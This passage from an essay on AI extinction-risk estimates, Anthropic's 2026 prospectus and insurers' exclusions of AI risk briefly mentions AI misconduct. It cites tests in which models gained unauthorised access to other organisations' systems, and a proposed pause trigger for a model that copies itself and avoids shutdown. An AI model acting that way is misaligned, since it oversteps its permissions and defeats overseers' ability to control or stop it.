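The more serious problem is that speakers and listeners may understand the same figure differently. Axios observes that inside a laboratory, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outside it sounds like the head of safety at Boeing telling passengers they face a one in ten chance of catastrophe. If researchers do use the figure that way, outsiders are still right to take it literally, because being unsure is not a reason to say 10 per cent. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a man who is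 asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He knows nothing about volcanoes but thinks it would be arrogant to rule an eruption out, so he says 5 per cent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high. A geologist can correct him, but nobody can say how much of the 10 per cent for AI comes from the same reluctance to rule something out.

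Critics also suspected a commercial motive, since Anthropic was weeks from a planned share sale and a product powerful enough to end the world sounds valuable. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) places such suspicions in a longer history by retelling the story of an astrologer who correctly predicted a death at the court of Louis XI. The king, who planned to have the astrologer killed, asked him to predict the date of his own death. The astrologer saved his life by replying that he would die three days before the king. Harford argues that people make predictions to get attention, build a reputation or stay alive, as well as to describe the future. But a motive for saying something is not evidence that it is false, and Coxon had given up his job to say it.

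Harford argues more convincingly that an accurate forecast can still be useless. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers once forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate and still have been useless to them, because they had not asked whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of extinction was exactly 10 per cent wouldn't know from this whether to worry about engineered viruses, stolen models or systems that escape human control.

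He sees more promise in a project involving Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts against the smaller disasters and correct them. The forecasters put the chance of a disaster that kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. However, checking the forecasts against small disasters won't show that they are right about the largest.

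### Gowers and the layers of argument

The mathematician Timothy Gowers responded to the same uncertainty by trying to work out his own view. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that a colleague, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal, then gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked Gowers to advise his new institute. Gowers agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He admits he had avoided the subject for fear of what he might have to do if he became convinced.

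Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to anyone on first hearing the claim, the next holds the standard replies, and the one above that holds the replies to those replies. In January 2025 his own main objection was that an AI would need to want to kill people, and it was not clear that AI has wants. He came to see this as a bottom-layer argument, the kind that exasperates specialists. Carlsmith, for example, answers it by arguing that power can be useful to a system that makes plans, whatever its goal. A reader who works through the layers learns which reply she finds weak, which she can't learn from a survey median.

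Gowers does use one number. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. There are about 8.2 billion people, and

0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8.2 million.

The 0.1 must mean 0.1 percentage points. If mathematicians cut a 10 per cent risk by a thousandth, the expected saving would be only 820,000 lives. Both calculations depend on how much the work reduces the risk, and nobody has a record of that either.

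### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case against these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), two years before Hubinger's post. They object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, but not to people making them as an academic exercise or for private decisions. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or asking for trust in her judgement, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

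Estimating a probability by induction requires a reference class, a set of similar past events. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that choosing one always takes some intuition, but argue that the choice matters more in some cases than in others. For car accidents, they suggest, two reasonable choices might give risks 20 per cent apart, a difference an insurer can tolerate. For AI, forecasters have tried extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

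Deduction requires a theory of how the event comes about. Narayanan and Kapoor give asteroids as the exception among existential risks. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often larger ones should occur. Physicists can use nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Extrapolating from small impacts to large ones is reasonable because asteroids are a purely physical system.

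The same extrapolation is much less safe where people are involved. titotal describes a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the number of deaths follows a statistical curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a chance of about 3 in a billion that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the death tolls in the catalogue span only about three powers of ten, and extinction lies seven powers of ten further on. If the curve bends down slightly, the chance is a thousand times smaller. AI has no comparable curve to extend. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't show whether people could control it.

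Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

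### Whether a track record could settle it

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate may still deserve trust if her past forecasts were good. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't justify that trust either, even in principle. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never states a probability below 1 per cent, so he overstates every risk smaller than that. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to show that F is better.

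With the Brier score, the squared error described earlier, the two differ only on the 1 per cent of events whose true chance is below 1 per cent. On those events G's expected score is worse by 0.01²/3 on average. Over all events, F's advantage per forecast is therefore

0.01 × 0.01² / 3 = 0.00000033.

Luck changes a single forecast's score by about 0.3. Its effect on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so it takes roughly a trillion forecasts before the advantage stands out. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of exaggerating tiny risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

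That conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck affects both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. About 100,000 questions are then enough, or about 1,000 if the organiser also picks only events with a true chance below 1 per cent. That is still a lot, but weather services and insurers handle more. Such a test could show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general, but not whether she exaggerates the risk from AI, so their objection about reference classes still holds there. They point out that nobody would believe a prediction that aliens will land within a year just because the person making it had an excellent record on elections.

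The Cosmos Institute essay *Not Even Wrong* generalises the complaint, proposing to judge whether a probability is useful by asking "whether the world can correct it". In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish records that about 36 in 100 children died before six. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's registers would have shown his mistake. The essay questions what outcome would show that a p(doom) of 30 per cent was wrong.

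No single outcome would prove a p(doom) of 10 per cent wrong, and the same is true of a 30 per cent chance of rain. But rain forecasts are made repeatedly, so they can be checked against a record. Some p(doom)s are easier to test than others. If one person gives extinction by 2036 a 95 per cent chance and another gives it 5 per cent, and everyone is still alive in 2037, the result favours the second by 19 to 1. The same result would favour someone who had said 0.1 per cent over Hubinger, who said a little over 10 per cent, by only 1.1 to 1. An extreme pessimist who names a date therefore runs a much greater risk of looking foolish than Hubinger does.

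### Reasons that citizens can check

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people reasons when it limits what they may do, because they can't ignore the limits as they could a tip for the Kentucky Derby. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a rule against releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. Such a rule would burden particular companies and researchers, who could fairly ask why, and a 5 per cent estimate from a survey of experts would be a poor justification.

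Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. They would use the term for a figure about a thousand times lower. They argue that experts put precise numbers on vague fears, and that policymakers then take from those numbers only a vague sense of danger.

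This is a strong argument against relying on a bare figure such as Hubinger's. It has much less force against a chain of reasons like Carlsmith's, because a citizen can read the six premises and reject one. It also doesn't show that policy should do without judgements of likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. That is a comparative probability about an event with no reference class, and by their own standard citizens could ask how they reached it. A reader of the essay made roughly this objection, adding that if the forecasts are unreliable, governments can't be confident that leaving development unrestricted is right either.

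### Numbers as a way of being held to account

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, defended stating numerical probabilities in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. People make claims about the future anyway, such as when they call a risk "negligible". When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers to put figures on phrases such as "probable" and "little chance", their answers varied widely. If Hubinger had followed Gold's advice and written only that AI might well kill everyone, one reader could have taken him to mean 2 per cent and another 60 per cent.

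A stated number also lets other people see how a forecaster's view changes. In December 2021 Metaculus forecasters gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45 per cent by 28 January and 70 per cent by 11 February, while some news outlets were assuring readers that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This speaks well of forecasting, but the invasion settled the question within three months, whereas people who forecast extinction can be checked only on their nearer-term predictions.

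Even so, publishing a number exposes the reasoning a little. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports an increase from 3.38 to 17.42 per cent in a year. The decimals are too precise, since nobody can tell 17.42 from 17, but the size of the change is informative. The odds rose from about 1:29 to about 1:5, a sixfold increase. If new evidence caused all of it, Robins must think that the events of that year were six times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one. A reader can ask which events those were, which "I have become more worried" would not have prompted anyone to do.

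Using numbers can also expose mistakes, including one in the Metaculus manager's own defence. The manager describes someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which this person considers 1 per cent likely. But a 1 per cent chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's whole estimate. Nobody could have caught the error if the example had used words such as "remote" and "more concerned".

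titotal accepts that a rough number can sometimes beat none, and explains why extinction is a bad case for it. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it lies somewhere between ten thousand people and a billion, so a guess can be wrong only by so much. A probability has no such floor. The chance of extinction might be one in ten or one in ten billion, and nothing in everyday knowledge rules out most of the range.

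### Acting without a number

Those who defend stated probabilities often add that a person who refuses to give one still reveals one by acting. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 trillion dollars, and that a long pause in AI development would cost 70 trillion and remove four-fifths of the risk. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, the pause is worth its cost when

*p* × 0.8 × 1,000 > 70, or *p* > 8.75 per cent.

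A government that rejects the pause because it costs too much is acting as though *p* were below 8.75 per cent, even if no official has written that down. This inference holds only if the government is weighing expected costs. If it rejects the pause on the grounds that it has no right to impose one, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, its decision reveals nothing about *p*.

They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people, whereas the philosopher Huw Price puts it on whoever wants to dismiss the danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before one can safely ignore it. The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail, and managers overruled them. Management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance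 of disaster, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked afterwards put it at about 1 in 100.

Price suggests a limit for AI risk based on airline safety. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, there is roughly one accident per 10 million flights, which he offers as a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk to the species. Almost everyone's estimate exceeds this limit. Even David Thorstad, the most sceptical of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave about 1 in 5 million, which is twice the limit. Price's comparison can therefore show that the danger deserves attention, but it can't help anyone choose between a modest research programme and a ban, because 1 in 5 million and 1 in 5 are both over the limit.

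Price expects the objection that engineers have objective probabilities and AI forecasters don't. He answers that the difference is one of degree, since there had been no large statistical trials of the shuttle either. He adds that doing nothing is also a choice, so people have to rely on rough, contested judgements, which are all they have. He also considers Pascal's mugging, the worry that anybody could block any project by inventing a sufficiently terrible outcome with a tiny probability. He thinks this worry doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept this answer, because they think those probabilities are baseless.

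Price quotes a passage by the philosopher Heather Douglas that explains much of the disagreement. Douglas observes that an emergency room treats many people who are not having a heart attack, because missing one is so dangerous, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid punishing the innocent. Price applies the emergency room's standard to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor apply the court's. Each standard is reasonable for some decisions. A doctor may order a test on slight suspicion but needs much better grounds to operate, and a government could likewise fund research or require companies to report accidents on evidence that would not justify a ban.

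### Probabilities that depend on what people do

A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out a difficulty for both optimists and pessimists, which is that the probability of a catastrophe depends partly on what people do to prevent it. The chance that a large asteroid will kill everyone is very low partly because people would try to deflect it, so it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to try. AI risk has no natural baseline, because AI would not exist without human activity.

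For example, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if governments do nothing and 2 per cent if they sign a strong treaty, and gives the treaty an 80 per cent chance. Her p(doom) is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 per cent.

If ministers read "5.6 per cent", feel reassured and drop the treaty, the risk becomes 20 per cent. A second forecaster could reach the same 5.6 per cent while believing that the treaty makes no difference. Anyone deciding about the treaty needs to know the risk with it and the risk without it, and neither can be worked out from the single number.

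This may be why Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic people in the debate, also dislikes trading p(doom)s. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that disaster is close to certain if the companies continue. But according to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Two people who both say 20 per cent might answer "better testing" and "a worldwide ban", which would reveal a much larger disagreement than their numbers showed.

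Specialists in existential risk argued about estimation methods well before the public did. In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox compared ten ways of quantifying the likelihood of an existential catastrophe, from one person's opinion to fault trees. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, replied that the easiest methods generally give the poorest results, so better numbers take more work. Posting a p(doom) on X requires about as little work as an estimate can. Baum added that a decision often does not depend on the probability at all, and that analysts should start with the decision to find out whether it does.

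### Ranges and rules

A person can express a degree of belief as a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. De Finetti identified a degree of belief with the single price a person considers fair for a bet. Someone who is very unsure may have two prices instead. She might buy a ticket that pays £100 for anything up to £1, sell one for anything over £20, and refuse to trade in between. Her probability is then a range from 1 to 20 per cent, which philosophers call imprecise. No bookmaker can trap her in a Dutch book, because she declines the bets it would require. She can't bet on extinction, but stating the range is still a more honest description of her state of mind than saying 10 per cent. Shear's "5 to 50 per cent" may be a belief of this kind, or he may hold a precise belief that keeps changing.

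The difficulty comes when she has to choose. Suppose the earlier example also includes a package of safeguards, such as independent testing and accident reporting, which costs 2 trillion dollars and removes 30 per cent of the risk. The probability of catastrophe without any action lies somewhere between 0.1 and 20 per cent. Each policy's total expected cost, in trillions of dollars, is its price plus the expected loss from the remaining risk. With safeguards and a probability of 10 per cent, this is 2 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 72.

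| Policy | If *p* is 0.1% | If *p* is 10% | If *p* is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1 | 100 | 200 | 90 |
| Safeguards | 2.7 | 72 | 142 | 32 |
| Long pause | 70.2 | 90 | 110 | 69.2 |

A cautious rule, formalised by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler in 1989, is to judge each policy by the least favourable probability in the range. Here that is 20 per cent, which makes the pause the best choice. An insurer follows similar reasoning when it holds enough capital to satisfy every credible hurricane model. The last column shows another rule, which is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much more a policy costs than the policy that would have been best had the probability been known. If *p* is really 0.1 per cent, the pause wastes 69.2 trillion, and if it is 20 per cent, carrying on costs 90 trillion more than pausing. Under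 this rule, the safeguards are the best choice.

A simpler method is to find the values of *p* at which the best choice changes. Safeguards are better than carrying on once *p* is above 0.67 per cent, and the pause is better than safeguards only above 13.6 per cent. Two officials who put *p* at 1 and 10 per cent therefore don't need to settle their disagreement, because both would choose safeguards. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would still lead to carrying on, and Scott Alexander's 20 per cent to the pause.

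All of these rules still require judgement. If the top of the range were 30 per cent instead of 20, the pause would have the smallest maximum regret, so whoever sets the range may be deciding the policy. The assumed loss matters just as much. If it were 10,000 trillion dollars, the pause would become the best choice at a probability of 1.4 per cent, and someone who counts future generations might think that loss far too low.

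Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The safeguards in this example fail that test unless they bring other benefits worth 2 trillion dollars, perhaps by preventing ordinary fraud and hacking. Some real safeguards probably do pay for themselves through such benefits. But requiring every policy to pass the test at zero risk would exclude any policy whose only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, and few people would accept that requirement for asteroids or nuclear reactors.

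The Cosmos Institute suggests that governments can act without a p(doom), with methods they already use for pandemics. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and decide in advance which observed harms would lead them to do more. An official might propose, for instance, that a pause begin if testers find a model that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics in the 2023 project agreed that this event would raise their estimates tenfold. People with very different p(doom)s could accept such a trigger, since those who think the event unlikely would not expect a pause. The trigger would work only if the warning came before the catastrophe and left enough time to act, and forecasters can only guess whether it would.

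## Anthropic's prospectus and the insurers who exclude AI

Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale on 26 October 2026, seven weeks after its employee Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. The company now had to describe the danger to investors, who could sue if the description misled them.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus contains almost 70,000 words of risk factors, more than four times as many as Meta's. Many of the risks are financial, such as computing contracts that Anthropic must pay for even if demand falls. Others concern the technology, including four models that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills.

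ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the sentence on extinction, in which Anthropic mentions concerns, "both within our organization" and among outsiders, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. The company also concedes that its present safeguards are incomplete and have sometimes failed. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026) reports a further warning that, after a catastrophic incident, any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover the harm.

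Neither warning includes a probability, and the extreme passages that Mills picked out contain no percentages. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put his p(doom) at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan. She defines p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's 25 per cent was for things going very badly, which is a broader outcome.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice". The wording supports him on this point, because the passive voice lets a company report that concerns have been raised without saying whether it shares them.

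### What a risk factor is for

American securities rules require a company that offers shares to the public to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. If the prospectus leaves out an important fact, investors who lose money can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares. The website The State of AI pointed out in September that Anthropic had until then faced unusually few consequences for discussing existential risk. Its officers and directors would now have to sign the company's statements on the subject.

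These rules give lawyers a reason to include remote dangers, because leaving one out could hurt the company far more than warning about something that never happens. The fact that extinction is on the list is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic thinks it likely. Amodei's interviews are much better evidence of what he believes.

In 1988 the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its size. In principle, a company must weigh the likelihood of a danger before deciding whether to disclose it, but it need not publish the result. Anthropic's lawyers had little reason to include a figure, because they would have had to defend "10 per cent" to investors who asked how the company had worked it out, and Amodei's degree of belief would have been a poor justification.

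Extinction also matters less to the price of a share than a smaller catastrophe does. An investor choosing between Anthropic's shares and a government bond would lose either one if everybody died, so the chance of extinction gives her no reason to prefer the bond. A smaller catastrophe could bankrupt Anthropic while the bond kept paying interest. A 2 per cent chance each year of an incident that would wipe out the shareholders would take about two percentage points off the expected yearly return on the shares. The warning about insurance is therefore more useful to an investor than the warning about humanity.

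### Capacity, expertise and probability

Anthropic's insurance may be too small even for a disaster far smaller than an existential catastrophe. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company's admission that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that some of the company's indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) have no upper limit.

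"Capacity" is the amount of money that insurers can put at stake, so a lack of it makes a catastrophe incalculable only in the sense that nobody can pay for the damage. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. If the company spent all of it on the victims of a trillion-dollar accident, they would get about 13 cents for each dollar they lost.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that insurers may lack expertise as well as capacity. A lack of expertise comes closer than a lack of capacity to implying that no probability is defensible, since an underwriter who doesn't understand a hazard can't justify a price for it. But someone else might understand the hazard better than insurers do. The uncapped indemnities have no contractual limit, but a company can't pay out more than it can raise.

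The prospectus is consistent with Amodei's 25 per cent estimate, because Anthropic does not claim in these passages that nobody can give a probability. Amodei may think a disaster fairly likely and also think that no insurer could pay for it.

### What insurers exclude

The fullest account of the market is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the research, and one of the paper's four recommendations is an idea Fathom developed.

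Insurers wrote most current business policies before companies began using generative AI, and people in the industry generally agree that those policies cover it. But standard clauses excluding AI became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers have applied to American state regulators to use exclusions. The regulators reportedly approved more than 80 per cent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insurers do not have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, for example, obtained approval for one but said it had no current plans to use it.

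Some of the clauses are broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a shop could lose its cover for a customer's fall on a wet floor if the customer's lawyer alleged that AI had planned the cleaning rota.

CSIS reproduces a grid that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance policy. The policies exclude the risk in 90 of the 112 combinations. This count is a poor measure of the industry's retreat, though CSIS uses it as one, because a business doesn't need every policy to cover every risk. If exactly one policy covered each risk, the grid would show 98 exclusions and the business would have no gap. A business has a gap only where no policy covers a risk, and CSIS says this is true of several risks.

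Businesses can still insure against many ordinary accidents involving AI. Liability policies pay for injuries and property damage from faulty AI, cyber policies pay for breaches of privacy, and employment policies pay when a hiring tool discriminates. A few specialists sell cover for AI itself. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, pays when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers up to 25 million dollars per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to 50 million.

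AI developers need much more cover. By October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to 300 million dollars of cover for emerging AI risks, one-fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive sets some money aside for claims, but it brings in no outside money unless it buys reinsurance.

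### Why they exclude it

Insurers often assess new risks against nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association, the industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI in 2025 and found that it failed three. CSIS consistently lists two of these as the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about the customer, but it gives the third as the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another. Insurers have poor records of both loss frequency and average loss size.

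The maximum loss is a problem because many businesses use the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each of which would lose 1 million dollars if its AI model failed. If they all use the same model, and it has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the expected loss is 100 million dollars a year, but a failure would cost 10 billion. If they are evenly divided among four such models that fail independently, the expected loss is the same, but one failure would cost 2.5 billion.

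An insurer that wants enough capital to cover its losses in all but one year in 250 needs 10 billion dollars in the first case. In the second it needs only 2.5 billion, because the chance that two or more models fail in the same year is about 1 in 1,700. Signing up more businesses does little to spread the risk unless they use different models. The smaller figure also assumes that the models fail independently. An attack that worked on all four would make them fail together, as the flood did with the backup diesels.

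The shortage of data is just as serious. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed a passenger, and the engineering firm Arup lost 25 million US dollars after criminals used AI to fake its executives on video. The average of two such losses is of little use for predicting the next one. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI, let alone how carefully.

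The newest models can be the hardest to assess. Ed Pocock, writing for the broker Gallagher, asks what happens when developers keep their most capable models from the evaluators insurers rely on, as Anthropic did with Mythos. According to a June 2026 Gallagher Re analysis quoted by CSIS, insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

That is Knight's distinction, but he also knew that underwriters sometimes sell cover under uncertainty. Specialist insurers do this by capping what each policy can pay. Suppose an insurer sells 50 million dollars of cover, believes the chance of a full claim is 1 per cent a year, and charges 500,000 dollars a year. If the chance is really 5 per cent, it loses an average of 2 million dollars a year. A sound company can survive that loss, but it could not survive the same mistake on a policy for 50 billion dollars.

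The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about AI's insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and predict a separate market like the one for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. To help insurers learn faster, it wants a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the system American pilots use to report near misses. It also wants states to adopt Fathom's idea of licensing independent bodies to check companies' AI systems. Both measures would help insurers price common accidents, much as records of pumps and valves helped Rasmussen's team. They would help less with a catastrophe, unless engineers could show how small failures combine to cause one.

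### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI liability, has proposed rules for what he calls critical AI occurrences, meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. They would claim only against the developer, not against a hospital or bank that had used its model. As with nuclear power, the law would cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance.

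Trout wants compulsory cover partly because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 billion dollars and cuts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. It then prevents an expected loss of

0.008 × 1,000 billion = 8 billion dollars a year,

so it is worth buying. But a company with 131 billion dollars to lose saves itself only 0.008 × 131, or about 1 billion, and has a financial reason to go without.

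An insurer can correct this by making the safeguard a condition of cover. It might want to because, as the research institute LawAI explains, every accident a customer avoids once the policy is sold saves the insurer money. But a lower cap on liability, while making the risk easier to insure, also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. If liability stops at 20 billion dollars, the safeguard saves the developer and its insurer together only 160 million dollars a year, so they would have even less reason to pay 5 billion for it than an uninsured company with 131 billion at stake.

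Trout therefore expects insurers not only to charge premiums but also to study how accidents could happen, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation. The record of cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that they will. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study CSIS cites, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, imposed shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently.

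Competition among insurers could also defeat another of Trout's aims, which is to correct developers' underestimates of danger. If several developers each judge whether a new kind of system is safe, the first to release it may well be the one that most underestimated the danger. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is the bidder who most overvalued the prize. An insurer provides a second opinion, but a developer who can shop around will tend to find the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk. American nuclear insurers avoided this by forming pools, and AI insurers would probably need to do the same.

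The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance like that required for nuclear power. CSIS objects that the United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, whereas tens of thousands of organisations have built AI models into their work. The site of a reactor accident is obvious, but after an AI failure lawyers could spend years arguing over whether the developer, the cloud company or the customer caused the loss. Trout's rule that only the developer is liable would settle who pays, but victims would still have to show that the developer's model caused the loss.

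### A public backstop

Congress could also promise to pay for losses that private insurers can't. CSIS recommends preparing such a backstop now and introducing it in stages once better data exist. Its figures come from a July 2026 report by AIUC and others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, a pool funded by the industry would then pay up to some tens of billions, and the government would pay for losses beyond that.

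With an industry pool of 20 billion dollars, taxpayers would pay nothing for a 10 billion dollar accident and 79.5 billion for a 100 billion dollar accident. Automatic government payment for AI losses above the other two layers would go further than the nuclear arrangement, because American law promises no particular sum above the nuclear industry's share. CSIS nevertheless presents the two arrangements as the same.

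A guarantee has a cost even before anyone claims on it, although CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right, because nobody would ever use it. If the chance of the 100 billion dollar accident is 1 per cent a year, the government's promise is worth 795 million dollars a year to the industry, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth 79.5 million. Giving it away is a subsidy, and it may encourage developers to take more risk, a criticism the AIUC report makes of the federal terrorism scheme. To charge a fair price, the government would need to know the probability of an accident, and the two used here differ by a factor of ten.

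Trout also proposes that the government charge developers a fee for risks that private insurers can't cover. The government would base the fee on a survey of experts, including the developers themselves, and score their answers with a method designed to reward honesty. But honest answers can still depend on how a question is worded. The researchers in Grace's survey had no evident reason to lie, and their median estimate still doubled when the question named a cause.

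Congress would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to Merck's claim of about 1.4 billion dollars, and they did not settle until January 2024. CSIS wants a statute to specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies them.

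### Bonds and rehearsed disasters

Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens, could raise money to cover AI accidents, as they have for hurricanes. Supporters hope that the interest rate would also show how dangerous investors think AI is, and that safer developers would pay less.

The rate would be difficult to interpret. Suppose a bond pays 6 per cent a year more than a safe investment. Investors who insist on earning twice their expected loss must think the yearly chance of losing everything is 3 per cent, while those who insist on six times must think it is 1 per cent. Buyers of AI bonds might well demand a large margin, because a serious AI accident, like a very large terrorist attack, would probably also reduce the value of shares they own.

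Insurers could also rehearse an AI disaster without estimating its probability. The request to American insurers about a car bomb in Atlanta was part of a yearly exercise. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes other scenarios from that exercise. In one, a cyberattack shuts down several cloud-computing platforms and the hospitals and banks that depend on them. In another, a bomb in a shipping container destroys much of a port.

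A regulator could just as easily ask what each insurer would owe if a widely used model gave hospitals the wrong drug doses for a week. The answers could be valuable because the AIUC report estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither mention nor price it. Adding them up would give a rough idea of whether the industry could pay, which Anthropic questioned in its prospectus. But the answers would be unreliable while insurers don't know which models their customers use. An insurer that learned it would owe 3 billion dollars would also still not know what premium to charge, because it wouldn't know how likely the loss was.

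### Weil's punitive damages

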